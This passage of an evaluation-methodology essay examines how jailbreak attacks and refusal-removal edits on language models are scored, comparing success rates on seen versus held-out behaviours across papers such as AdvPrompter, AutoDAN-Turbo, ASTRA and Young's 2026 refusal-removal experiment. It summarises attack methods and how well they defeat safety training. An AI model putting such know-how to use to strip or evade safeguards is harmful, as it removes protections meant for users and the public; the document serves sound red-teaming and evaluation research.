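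The researchers had good reason to keep improving an attack when its success rate was low. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which shared 29 scenarios with the automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. The automated result was therefore a valid lower bound on the attack success rate, but it was 31 percentage points below what the contestants achieved together. This comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run.

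These evaluations did not need held-out behaviours because they tested claims about the defences. If a defence's designers report that attacks almost never succeed, a high success rate on the same benchmark refutes that claim, even if each attack works only once. Nasr and colleagues say they did not aim to compare the defences, and they warn that the figures may not be comparable.

### Where the argument stops

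The worst-case argument replaces held-out testing only if the attack starts from scratch on every behaviour and the paper states the attack's budget. Each behaviour is then a separate trial of the same procedure. If nobody tuned the procedure on the tested behaviours, and they are a fair sample, running it on new behaviours should give a similar success rate.

When an attack on one request starts from results found on others, the budget for that request alone understates the total search needed. Andriushchenko and colleagues used successful results on easier requests as starting points for harder ones, which raised the success rate on the smallest Llama-2-Chat model from 50% to 100%. All the successes still count as evidence that the model can fail on those requests. But an adversary who wanted only one of the harder outcomes would also have to run the earlier searches to get a starting point.

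A shared template causes a similar problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues customised their template for each model but not for each request, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo the template alone reached a 100% success rate, so that figure describes one reusable attack. If developers tune a template on the test list, none of the behaviours on that list are held out.

Sharing one attack across behaviours can also make it stronger. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, tested one method both ways on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Attacks fitted to one behaviour at a time succeeded on 56% of 100 behaviours. A single attack fitted jointly to 25 behaviours succeeded on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 held-out ones. The 56% was a valid but loose lower bound on the model's vulnerability, so fitting to each behaviour separately does not guarantee the strongest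 test.

The argument does not support a claim that an attack generalises. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one domain of misuse. By this criterion, its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The word "universal" implies that an attack will work on requests outside the test, which can only be shown by trying it on new requests.

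Training on more examples can even make an attack less effective against safety policies (rules about kinds of harm) that it was not trained on. *Jailbreak-Zero* (January 2026) fine-tuned an attacker model on up to 5,000 examples for each of nine policies. Success on policies outside the training set fell above 3,000 examples per policy, which the paper attributes to overfitting. The researchers settled on 2,000 per policy.

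### One method under two labels

Some papers now present a single method both as an attack on given behaviours and as a reusable attack for new ones. This practice has a precedent in image research. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) contrasted ordinary alterations, which an attacker has to compute from scratch for each image, with a single alteration that fools a classifier on most images. Because the single alteration is reusable, they measured how often it fooled the classifiers on the 10,000 images used to compute it and on 50,000 others. In one of their two settings, the two rates were within two percentage points of each other for all six classifiers.

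*All you need to break LLMs* calls its method an "adapting" attack when it is aimed at given behaviours, and an amortised policy, one whose training effort is spread over many uses, when it is applied to new ones. The paper splits the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours into 60 for training and 40 held out, with the same mix of categories in each. Every attack except one low-budget baseline could use up to 512 responses from the target model per behaviour.

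The first label overstates the experiment. To save money, the researchers trained one attacker per target model on all 60 behaviours, rather than one per behaviour. The score on those 60 is therefore a success rate on seen behaviours, and the worst-case argument does not make it equivalent to the result of 60 separate attacks. Success rates on the 40 held-out behaviours were mostly similar or higher, which the researchers attributed partly to those behaviours being easier.

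*Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) also divides its behaviours, using groups of ten to test how well its algorithm generates attack strategies and the remaining requests to test whether those strategies generalise. One of the groups of ten contains the first behaviour from each of JailbreakBench's ten categories.

| Work | Fitted and scored on the same items | Scored on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 10,000 images, jointly | 50,000 images |
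| *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* | 100 behaviours, one at a time; 25 jointly | 100 behaviours |
| *All you need to break LLMs* | 60 behaviours, jointly | 40 behaviours |
| *Evolving Jailbreaks* | groups of 10 behaviours | the remaining requests |

Only the 2023 paper has a column of results for attacks fitted to one behaviour at a time. In the other three papers, the middle column measures how well an attack fits a set of behaviours.

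### Which claim a number supports

An attack is optimised against one behaviour at a time if it would have been the same without the other behaviours on the list. A reader can usually check this from details in the methods section, such as how each search starts, how many attacker models the researchers trained, and which requests they used to choose settings and templates.

- **Yes, and the paper states the budget.** The rate is a lower bound on the target's weakness for these behaviours. It also estimates what the same search would achieve on new behaviours from the same source, if someone reran it in full.
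- **No, and the scored behaviours helped to shape the attack.** The rate shows that the target model can fail on these behaviours. It does not show how the attack would do on others.
- **No, but the scored behaviours played no part in shaping it.** The rate estimates how well the finished attack works on new behaviours of the same kind.

If the methods section leaves the question open, even in a strong paper, the reader should assume the second case. For their two HarmBench results, Nasr and colleagues updated the attacker model's weights as it made its attempts, but they do not state whether they reset the weights between behaviours. Their success rates of 98% and 100% refute the defences' original claims, but are not enough to predict the attacker's success on new requests.

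## Experiments that score one attacker on seen and unseen behaviours

A few studies score the same learned attacker on the behaviours used to train it and on unseen behaviours. The attacker's reported advantage on seen behaviours ranges from 29 percentage points on one target model to minus 22 on another, where it did better on unseen behaviours. Much of this spread comes from ordinary causes such as the number of attempts allowed or an uneven split between seen and unseen behaviours.

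The two oldest studies are now mainly of historical interest. The first is the 2023 paper that introduced AdvBench and an attack fitted jointly to many requests. The second, *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), splits the AdvBench requests into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Its attacker is an LLM that writes a separate attack for each request, and the paper compares it with a shared attack of the 2023 kind on the same split. The two recent studies are *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* and *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*.

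| Work and attack | Measure | Seen / held-out behaviours | Runs | Judge | Seen rate | Held-out rate | Optimism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 AdvBench paper, shared attack | ASR | 25 / 100 | 1 attack | refusal phrases | 88% | 84% | 4 |
| Paulus and colleagues, attacker LLM | ASR@1 | 312 / 104 | 3 | refusal phrases | 59% | 45% | 15 |
| The same attacker | ASR@10 | 312 / 104 | 3 | refusal phrases | 81% | 76% | 5 |
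| Paulus and colleagues, shared attack | ASR@1 | 312 / 104 | 3 | refusal phrases | 54% | 45% | 9 |
| The same shared attack | ASR@10 | 312 / 104 | 3 | refusal phrases | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| *All you need to break LLMs*, attacker LLM | ASR@512 | 60 / 40 | 1 per target | StrongREJECT | 64% | 70% | −6 |
| *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, attacker LLMs | ASR per attempt | 8 / 39 | 3 | gpt-oss-120b | shown in a chart | 7% to 63% | not stated |

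The 2023 row covers one target model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rates from Paulus and colleagues are averages over six target models, and those from *All you need to break LLMs* are averages over eight. The optimism is calculated from the unrounded averages.

### More attempts can hide the gap

Paulus and colleagues give each rate for one attempt per behaviour and for ten. Their attacker LLM looks badly overfitted by the first measure and only slightly by the second:

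| Target model | Seen, 1 attempt | Held-out, 1 attempt | Optimism | Seen, 10 attempts | Held-out, 10 attempts | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56.7% | 33.4% | 23.3 | 93.3% | 87.5% | 5.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 48.7% | 19.5% | 29.2 | 81.1% | 67.5% | 13.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8.0% | 1.0% | 7.0 | 17.6% | 7.7% | 9.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 15.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% | 1.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 83.7% | 78.8% | 4.9 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 1.6 |
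| Pythia-12B | 89.5% | 80.3% | 9.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains the pattern. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p on a seen behaviour and with a lower probability q on a held-out one, and attempts are independent. The optimism at k attempts is then

optimism(k) = (1 − q)ᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 50% and q is 30%, the gap is 20 points at one attempt and 3 points at ten, because both rates are close to 100% by then. If p is 2% and q is 1%, the gap is 1 point at one attempt, 9 points at ten and 24 points at fifty, and is below 1 point at 512. More attempts therefore shrink the gap on a weak target model, but on a resistant one they widen it before shrinking it. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most resistant model in the table, is the only one whose gap grew between one attempt and ten.

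Real behaviours vary in difficulty, so the gap does not vanish as completely as in this example. But the result matters for *All you need to break LLMs*, which allows 512 responses per behaviour. With that many attempts, the success rate mostly reflects how many behaviours the attacker has any appreciable chance of succeeding on. An attacker could be twice as likely to succeed on each attempt at a seen behaviour and still score about the same on both sets.

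### Uneven difficulty

The attacker in *All you need to break LLMs* scored higher on held-out behaviours than on seen ones against six of its eight target models. Its optimism, the seen score minus the held-out score, ranged from −22 points for a Llama-3-8B model with a trained-in defence and an external detector to +10 points for another defended version of the same model. Not having seen a behaviour cannot help an attacker, so the negative values must have another cause.

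The baselines offer a check on the researchers' explanation that the 40 held-out behaviours are slightly easier. Some of the older attacks use nothing learned on one behaviour when attacking another, so any difference between their success rates on the two sets reflects difficulty or chance. Averaged over the eight target models, four such baselines scored between 0 and 4 points higher on the held-out behaviours. Difficulty may therefore account for part of the 6-point difference, and chance could easily account for the rest. When the true rate is about 65%, a comparison of 60 behaviours with 40 has a standard error of about 10 points. Averaging over the eight models reduces this error only partly, because all eight are tested on the same 100 behaviours and five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B.

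The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large optimism at this budget, but it could not distinguish an optimism of 10 points from none. The training procedure gives some reason to expect a small optimism. The researchers stopped each training cycle when the judge's average score on a separate evaluation set no longer improved, which is a standard guard against overfitting, and they did not use the 40 test behaviours for training or for choosing settings. However, the same judge was used for training and for scoring, so the attacker may have gained from the judge's mistakes on both seen and unseen behaviours.

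Attack success fell more when the target model changed than when the behaviours changed. A trained attacker kept most of its success when moved to a target model of similar robustness. But attackers trained on weakly defended models did poorly against robust ones, and attackers trained on robust models were also less successful against weak ones.

### What the attacker can store

Paulus and colleagues' results also allow a comparison between attackers that can hold different amounts of information. The shared attack is the same for every request, while the attacker LLM's output depends on the request, so only the LLM can treat seen requests differently from new ones. With one attempt per behaviour, the shared attack's success rate is on average 9 points higher on seen behaviours than on held-out ones, and the LLM's is 15 points higher. Their held-out rates are almost the same, so the LLM's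 6-point lead on seen behaviours largely disappears on new ones. The two methods also search differently, so capacity may not fully explain the difference.

In a second version, the attacker LLM first learned from successful attacks on a different model and then trained as before. This raised its average held-out rate from 45% to 49% and its seen rate from 59% to 66%, which widened the gap between them from 14 to 17 points.

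In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, an attacker trained on only eight behaviours with the best of three methods succeeded on 60% of single attempts at held-out behaviours against gemma-4-31b-it, and on 63% against gpt-oss-120b. The judge was strict and did not count a response as a success just because the model had not refused. However, all 47 behaviours came from one list of closely related tasks, so the result is only weak evidence that the attacker would generalise to different kinds of harm.

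The same study shows that the best way to train an attacker for one behaviour may not be the best way to train a reusable one. The researchers compared their own curriculum method with an older one called PRBO. When each attacker was trained and tested on a single difficult behaviour, the curriculum method had the higher average in all 12 combinations of behaviour and target model, and PRBO mostly failed. When one attacker trained on eight behaviours together, PRBO did better against both target models, on both seen and held-out behaviours. The researchers suggest that easier behaviours in a mixed set help an attacker learn to elicit harder ones. Training directly against the unmodified target model gave the least stable results. It averaged 56% on held-out behaviours against gpt-oss-120b but 7% against gemma-4-31b-it, where two of its three runs had almost no success.

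### Attacks fitted to a single request

Testing an attack only on the behaviours it was fitted to should overstate its success most when it was fitted to a single request, since nothing in the fitting rewards success on any other. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) measured how well such attacks work on other requests. The researchers fitted 1,200 attacks to Gemma2-2B-it, a small open-weight model, each on a single AdvBench behaviour. They then tried every attack on 741 harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, nearly 900,000 combinations, and scored the responses with StrongREJECT's classifier.

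Most of the attacks succeeded on more than 2% of the 741 requests (about 15), and the strongest succeeded on 20% to 60%. If the request used to fit an attack is among the 741, it adds at most 0.14 percentage points to that attack's rate, so nearly all of the successes were on requests not used for fitting.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers fitted attacks to ten individual requests, with three random seeds each, and tested them on other requests. The attacks succeeded on average 11% of the time on Gemma 2, 2% on Llama 3.1 and 35% on Qwen2.5. An attack that works on its own request would have an optimism of roughly 98 points on Llama 3.1 and 65 points on Qwen2.5. This range suggests that the gap depends on the target model's defences as well as on the method. If one weakness makes a model comply with many requests, even an attack fitted very narrowly will carry over to other requests.

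Fitting to more requests did not always produce a better reusable attack. For each seed, Ben-Tov and colleagues also fitted one attack jointly to all ten requests. At least one of the ten single-request attacks beat the joint attack in all three seeds on Qwen2.5, in two on Llama 3.1 and in none on Gemma 2. The comparison slightly favours the single-request attacks, because they get ten chances on the evaluation requests and the joint attack gets only one.

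### When a library stops learning

Attack methods that store what worked can keep learning during a test. Three papers that report results on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours each handle this differently.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) built a library of descriptions of successful approaches, each with an example. The system first filled the library using 50 requests from a list other than HarmBench. It then went through all 400 HarmBench behaviours five times, making up to 150 attempts per behaviour on each pass and adding to the library. Finally, the researchers froze the library and scored one more pass over the same 400 behaviours. None of these behaviours were held out, because the system could already have made 750 attempts on each.

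The best version of AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 57.7% over eight target models, against 33.1% for the strongest baseline. The researchers gave the baselines the same total number of iterations, which makes the effort more equal, but a baseline that starts afresh on each behaviour still can't use its earlier successes. The reported figures are best read as success rates on seen behaviours.

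*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started its scored HarmBench run with an empty library, which grew during the run. Each behaviour was new to the library when its turn came, much as in progressive validation, so the average success rate of 80.6% over eight target models reflects the library's average state during the run. The system had up to ten attempts per behaviour and could learn from earlier attempts before making later ones. The result is therefore an ASR@10 for an adaptive search that starts with whatever the library holds when it reaches each behaviour.

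ASTRA's average over five target models fell from 71.9% to 48.5% when retrieval from its library was switched off. Each behaviour is new to the library in this protocol, so most of those 23 points must come from what ASTRA learned from other behaviours or from earlier attempts at the same one. However, ASTRA looks up entries by the similarity between requests, so a reworded duplicate later in the list would retrieve the entry for the earlier version.

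Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, stopped all learning before they scored their method on HarmBench. The method trains a network to choose among attack ingredients, using 10,000 trials per target model on a separate collection of requests. The network has only 2,201 weights, which leaves little room to memorise requests. During training, the method excludes any combination of ingredients that has already succeeded, so it cannot raise its score by repeating one. The researchers processed the texts of the HarmBench behaviours together with the training texts, but the network received no verdicts on those behaviours before the test. They used different judges for training and scoring.

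| | Liu and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo | Liu and colleagues, ASTRA | Zymet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned before HarmBench | from 50 other requests | nothing | from 10,000 trials on other data |
| Learned on HarmBench before scoring | five passes over all 400 behaviours | nothing | nothing |
| Learned during scoring | no | yes | no |
| Attempts per behaviour in the scored pass | up to 150 | up to 10 | up to 150 |
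| Scoring judge | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier |
| The HarmBench score describes | a finished library on seen behaviours | a growing library on behaviours as they arrive | a finished method on held-out behaviours |

Zymet and colleagues report higher success rates than those published for AutoDAN-Turbo, with 93.4% against 67.2% on Llama-3-70B and 100% against 97.6% on Mistral-7B. They tested on held-out behaviours, while AutoDAN-Turbo's figures are for seen ones, which puts their method at a disadvantage. Their lead on Llama-3-70B is probably real, though the two systems also used different attacker models.

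The AutoDAN-Turbo and ASTRA researchers also each froze a library built on HarmBench and tested it on another list of requests. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than 4% on a set of unseen requests that the researchers assembled from four earlier studies. The ASTRA researchers used AdvBench-50, a list of 50 requests, and report minimal loss on most target models. Outside the library methods, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *Don't Say No* that their attack, which fits one shared string, performs well across various models and datasets.

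These results are encouraging, but if the new list is easier, it could hide how much testing on seen behaviours inflates the score, and neither library paper adjusts for difficulty. Running a method with no memory on both lists would measure the difference, as the baselines did for JailbreakBench. AutoDAN-Turbo's "unseen" set may also contain requests that helped to build the library. The set draws partly on AdvBench, and the first 50 requests used to build the library come from the study that ASTRA's developers cite as the source of AdvBench-50. The AutoDAN-Turbo paper says only that the unseen set differs from HarmBench.

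### Attacks that resemble an earlier winner

The gap between seen and held-out rates shows that something has carried over, but not what. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looked at individual attacks. Tava trained an attacker LLM on 96 AdvBench behaviours over 24 iterations. In each iteration the attacker wrote 16 attacks per behaviour, and HarmBench's classifier judged which succeeded. For every new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous iteration and checked whether that earlier attack had succeeded.

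In a run where the target model also trained to resist the attacks, attacks whose closest predecessor had won succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than the others over iterations 2 to 12 (95% interval 10.6 to 15.9). The difference was 13.5 points in a run with a fixed target model and 13.8 in a run with a slower-learning attacker. Attacks close to a winner succeeded about 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as the others. Over iterations 13 to 24, the difference was between 10 and 14 points.

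Tava compared attacks within each behaviour and then combined the differences, so the result is not simply due to easy behaviours having more winners. It is still only an association, because the target model may have a lasting weakness to a certain kind of attack on a certain behaviour, which would make both the old winner and its new neighbour succeed even if the attacker had learned nothing. Each of the three runs used a single seed, and the intervals reflect only the variation between behaviours.

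The distinction matters less for measuring optimism, because a method that remembers a winner has an advantage on that behaviour that it cannot have on a new one, whether it learned something from the winner or the winner only marked a weak spot. The size of the advantage depends on how often the method goes back to its winners. In iterations 2 to 6 of the first run, 13.4% of attacks had a winner as their closest predecessor, compared with 9.3% expected from the share of earlier attacks that succeeded. If those extra 4.1% of attacks were each 13.3 percentage points more likely to succeed, the overall success rate rose by only about half a point. If the association is causal, a library that started every attempt on a seen behaviour from an old winner could gain the full 13 points per attempt.

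Tava's attacker did not show a clear gap in success rate between seen and unseen behaviours. In the run with the fixed target model, between 51% and 67% of attacks on the 96 training behaviours succeeded in each of the last four iterations. After the last iteration, Tava scored 208 attacks on 26 other AdvBench behaviours, and 67% of the attacks succeeded. The 26 behaviours may be easier than the 96, and their results come from a slightly later version of the attacker, so the comparison is rough. Tava did not score the separate test behaviours.

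There may be no gap between seen and unseen behaviours because the attacker mostly learned a pattern that it used on every behaviour and could also use on new ones. By the end of that run, 80% to 92% of the valid training attacks in each iteration began with the same four words. Attacks on different behaviours had also become more similar in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.232 before training to 0.124 after it.

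## Refusal removal scored on search prompts and on held-out prompts

Refusal removal fits an edit to a model using a few hundred harmful requests, usually with harmless ones for contrast. Automated tools then try many settings for the edit and keep the one that leaves the fewest refusals on a development set.

In Young's November 2026 experiment, results were often better on new prompts than on the development prompts, even though picking the best of many settings should favour the development prompts. Most of the visible differences came from the choice of prompts and the method of counting refusals.

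### Five pairs of models and three sets of prompts

Young asked whether newer open-weight models resist refusal removal better than older ones. The developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) had reported that the older, direction-based methods often fail on recent models, while ARA does best on those models.

The experiment used five pairs of older and newer releases: one pair each from the Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families, and a large and a small pair from Qwen. Each method had 100 search trials on each model. With four methods on the eight larger models and five on the two small ones, this produced 42 edited models. The prompts had three separate uses:

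| Use | Harmful prompts | Source | Measure of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the edit (all methods but one) | 400 | one public list | none |
| Search and selection | 100 | another part of the same list | keyword count |
| Final scoring | 972 | JailbreakBench (100), XSTest (200), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (159), malicious-code requests that Young compiled (200) | WildGuard, an automatic judge |

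The table uses only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. Young finalized the held-out set before generating any responses to it, and also reports results without the few prompts that match the search list.

The next table gives the percentage-point change in refusal rate on held-out prompts from the older to the newer model in each pair. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

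| Pair | Unedited models | After direction-based removal (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Young concluded that refusal removal had not become uniformly harder. The OLMo pair fits the ARA developer's account well, but the large Qwen pair contradicts it. The OLMo pair's increase under direction-based editing was the only post-editing change that stood out under both ways of modelling the variation between repeated runs. In three pairs the newer model already refused more before editing, so part of the refusal that remained afterwards came from a higher starting point.

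A 100-trial search also does not find the edit that leaves the least refusal. Young scored eight edited models published by others, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original model. If a model still refuses often after such a search, that is therefore weak evidence that it resists refusal removal, just as a failed jailbreak is weak evidence that a safeguard holds.

### How well the development count predicted held-out refusal

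Across the 42 edited models, the rank correlation between the number of refusals on the development prompts and the held-out refusal rate was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.87. The development set was good enough to separate edits that worked from edits that failed. For example, one edit of Gemma-4-31B left 98 refusals on the 100 development prompts, and the edited model refused 90% of the held-out prompts, slightly more than the original did.

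The number of refusals on development prompts was less dependable for choosing between methods. The method with the fewest refusals on those prompts also left the fewest on held-out prompts in 7 of 12 comparisons (one for each of the ten models, plus a second run of the two small ones). A method picked at random would have left the fewest held-out refusals in about 3.

Selecting on the development set gave the wrong method in four of the ten first-run comparisons. In three of these, the chosen method was within about 2 points of the best. In the fourth, on OLMo-2-32B, the chosen method had 32 development refusals and a held-out refusal rate of 33.5%, while another method had 36 development refusals and a held-out rate of 3.6%. The gap of 4 refusals in 100 is smaller than the standard error of a single count, but the held-out rates differed by 30 points.

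Averaged over the 42 models, Young's figures give a refusal rate of 43% on the development prompts and 32% on the held-out ones. If selection had been the main source of error, refusal would have been higher on the held-out prompts. The held-out rate hardly changes when the same keyword count replaces the judge, so the measure of refusal does not explain the average difference.

Before editing, the models refused 98% of the development prompts but only 80% of the held-out ones. After editing, they kept about 44% of their original refusals on the development set and 39% on the held-out set. This rough comparison gives no sign that the development-set result is optimistic, but it could easily miss several points of optimism because the two sets come from different sources.

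Young also checked the development counts more directly by scoring 46 finished models again on the same 100 prompts. The count rose for 27 models and fell for 10, with an average rise of one refusal. We would expect a small rise when someone measures the lowest of many noisy counts again. But this check reuses the same prompts, so it cannot detect settings that suit those prompts by luck.

### Twenty-eight refusals that were mostly not refusals

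ARA's edit of Gemma-4-31B left 28 refusals on the 100 development prompts, but the judge found refusals in only 0.6% of responses to the held-out prompts. If success means a response that does not refuse, the edit succeeded on 72% of development prompts and 99.4% of held-out prompts, so its optimism, the first rate minus the second, is −27 points.

Overfitting cannot explain a negative value. Three things changed between the two figures: the edit itself, the prompts and the measure. Young's results allow them to be told apart:

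| Version of the edit | Prompts | Measure | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| as found in the search | 100 development | keyword count | 28% |
| as saved in the finished model | 100 development | keyword count | 21% |
| as saved in the finished model | 972 held-out | keyword count | 22.3% |
| as saved in the finished model | 972 held-out | judge | 0.6% |

The tool refits ARA's edit when it saves a model, which moved the count from 28 to 21. Changing the prompts made almost no difference. The other 22 points come from the choice of measure, because the keyword count and the judge scored the same held-out responses differently.

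The error would lead someone trying to remove refusals to underestimate the edit, because they would think it had left a quarter of the refusals in place. It would also falsely reassure someone assessing the model's safety by suggesting that a good part of the safety training survived when, by the judge's count, almost none did.

### What the keyword count measures

The search counts a development response as a refusal if any of 33 markers appears in its first 100 tokens. Some markers are phrases in which a model declines or refers to itself as an AI. Others are words such as "illegal" or "harmful", which a model may also use in a warning before it helps. A model can also decline in words that are not on the list. The count can therefore be too high or too low, but it takes little enough compute to run after every trial.

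Over the 42 edited models, the keyword rate on held-out prompts averaged 0.5 points above the judge's rate, with an interval from −1.0 to +1.9. Young had expected the keyword count to miss refusals, because the search rewards edits that avoid the markers whether or not the model complies. For individual models, the two rates differed by 7 points on average. The keyword rate was significantly higher for 14 models and significantly lower for 11.

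The near-perfect average results from errors that cancel. Young limited responses to 512 tokens. The keyword rate was 11 points above the judge's among responses that reached this limit and 10 points below it among those that ended sooner.

The amount of text searched also matters. When Young searched the whole response for markers instead of the first 100 tokens, the keyword rate rose to 8.4 points above the judge's. Long answers often contain a late disclaimer, which adds a marker to a response that the judge counts as compliance. Of the responses counted as refusals only by the keyword method, about 91% had no markers other than such safety and disclaimer words, according to a rough text search that Young did not validate.

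The keyword measure and the judge disagreed more after editing. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 on the unedited models and 0.40 on the larger edited ones. Two automatic judges still agreed with each other at 0.82 after editing, but they may share errors, and nobody labelled the responses by hand, so Young does not say which measure is right. Young estimates that having people label 100 disagreements for each pair of models would measure an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points.

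Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled responses to 50 harmful instructions in *Beyond a Single Direction*, which studies a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Phrase matching was correct for 68% of the responses. It recognised every response that was not a refusal but only 36% of the refusals, which implies that it found 9 of 25. A safety classifier was correct for 86%, with similar accuracy on both kinds. Young expected this undercount of refusals but did not find it, which suggests that the direction of the error depends on the model and the list of phrases.

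Refusal rates also do not measure harm directly. Of the larger edited models' responses that the judge did not call refusals, HarmBench's classifier labelled 75% harmful. In the large Qwen pair, one direction-based method left the newer model with a lower refusal rate than the older one (38.0% against 42.7%), which suggests that the newer model's safeguards were easier to remove. But the newer model also gave fewer harmful responses (39.9% against 44.5%), which suggests the opposite. When Young used harmful responses as the outcome, every method left the newer model in this pair less harmful than the older one.

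### How the development set could reverse a conclusion

The small Qwen pair gave the clearest reversal. The table shows refusals in the older and then the newer model after each edit:

| Method | Development refusals (of 100) | Held-out refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 55 → 30 | 20.6% → 54.6% |
| MPOA | 19 → 6 | 13.8% → 18.0% |
| SOM | 27 → 10 | 12.2% → 21.9% |
| J-space | 84 → 48 | 52.6% → 73.8% |
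| ARA | 8 → 6 | 4.7% → 18.9% |

All five methods left fewer refusals on the newer model when scored on the development prompts, so a developer with only these counts would have concluded that its safeguards were easier to remove. On the held-out prompts, all five left more refusals on the newer model. The difference between the unedited models helps to explain this reversal. Both refused 99 of the 100 development prompts, so those prompts could not show a difference between them, but the newer model's refusal rate on the held-out prompts was 16 points higher. Once that starting difference is subtracted, the direction-based methods were about equally effective on the two models.

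The conclusion about ARA also depended on the set. Averaged over the four larger pairs, the change from older to newer model was:

| | Development refusals (of 100) | Held-out refusal |
|---|---|---|
| After direction-based removal | +3 | +13 points |
| After ARA | +20 | +1 point |

On the development set, ARA's performance dropped far more on newer models than the older methods' did, which contradicts the report by ARA's developer, but the held-out averages support that report. In three of the four pairs, ARA's development change and its held-out change had opposite signs. Neither average is conclusive, since the interval for the held-out difference between the two kinds of method runs from −58 to +35 points when Young treats each pair as one observation.

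Some of this reversal is also due to how refusal is measured. In an analysis that pooled all the held-out prompts, ARA held up better than the older methods on newer models when the judge scored the responses, but this advantage disappeared with the keyword count on the full responses.

These problems also limited Young's checks on the rest of the design. The search allowed only edits that stayed close to the original model, and Young wanted to know whether a looser or tighter limit would change the results. Finished models existed only for the chosen limit, so the other limits could be compared only on development counts. On those counts, in three of the four larger pairs, ARA did better than the older methods at some limits and worse at others. Since the development counts had already disagreed with the held-out results, this is evidence about the stability of the development comparison,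 not the held-out one.

### One source of prompts, one apparent effect

A held-out set can mislead as well if its result depends on one of its sources. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model refused 4.7 points more of the 972 held-out prompts than the older one. On the 200 malicious-code requests that Young had compiled it refused 49.3 points more, while on the 772 prompts from public benchmarks it refused 6.8 points less. Weighted by the number of prompts, these give the overall figure:

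(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ +4.7

The whole apparent increase came from a fifth of the prompts. Without them, the newer Gemma looks slightly easier to edit. The unedited models differed in the same way, with the newer one's refusal rate 27 points higher on the code requests and about 6 points lower on the public prompts. Part of the effect therefore reflects what developers trained the newer model to refuse rather than how well its refusals withstand an edit.

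The code requests also accounted for about half of the average difference between the unedited models in the four larger pairs. The OLMo result did not depend on them, since its direction-based increase was 45 points on the public prompts and 5 on the code requests.

Both sources of prompts have limitations. Public benchmark prompts are held out from the edit, but they have been available for years, and Young points out that developers may have used them, or paraphrases of them, in the safety training of newer models. The code requests date from May 2026, so only the newest model in the study could have trained on them. But they cover only one kind of harm, and 15 of the 32 larger edited models refused none of them, which leaves little room to compare those models. Reporting each source separately, as Young does, lets readers see when the results differ.

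### Smaller studies that divide their prompts

Researchers usually fit steering on contrasting prompts, as they do weight edits. Their steering studies are typically smaller than Young's, and they divide their prompts in different ways.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) split AdvBench 80/20. They used 416 of its harmful requests, along with 512 harmless ones, to find the direction in the model's activity associated with refusal, and kept the other 104 for scoring. From many candidate directions, they chose the one most similar to the rest, without using verdicts on model responses. They then examined how responses to the held-out requests changed as they varied the steering. The split is sound for that purpose, but using those results to pick the most effective amount of steering would turn the 104 requests into a development set.

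Yang and colleagues fitted their steering on 100 harmful prompts drawn from AdvBench, HarmBench and two other collections, and tested it on 100 from JailbreakBench. They included only prompts that the unsteered model refused, so compliance started at 0% and every later success was due to the steering. In Young's study, the unedited models already answered about a fifth of the held-out prompts.

Steering made the model comply with 39% to 94% of the test prompts, depending on how the researchers handled its written reasoning. The 39% is the highest rate for any layer they steered, and they compared the layers on the same test prompts. With 100 prompts and a true rate near 40%, the standard error is about 5 points, so the best of 30 equally good and independent layers would score about 10 points too high. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real inflation is probably smaller, and it cannot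 explain the 55-point difference between conditions.

Steering can also make a model refuse more, which raises the same questions. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose their defence's settings on calibration data and left them unchanged for scoring. Their main test set has 900 harmful prompts in plausible disguises. On one target model the defence cut harmful responses from 90% to 26%.

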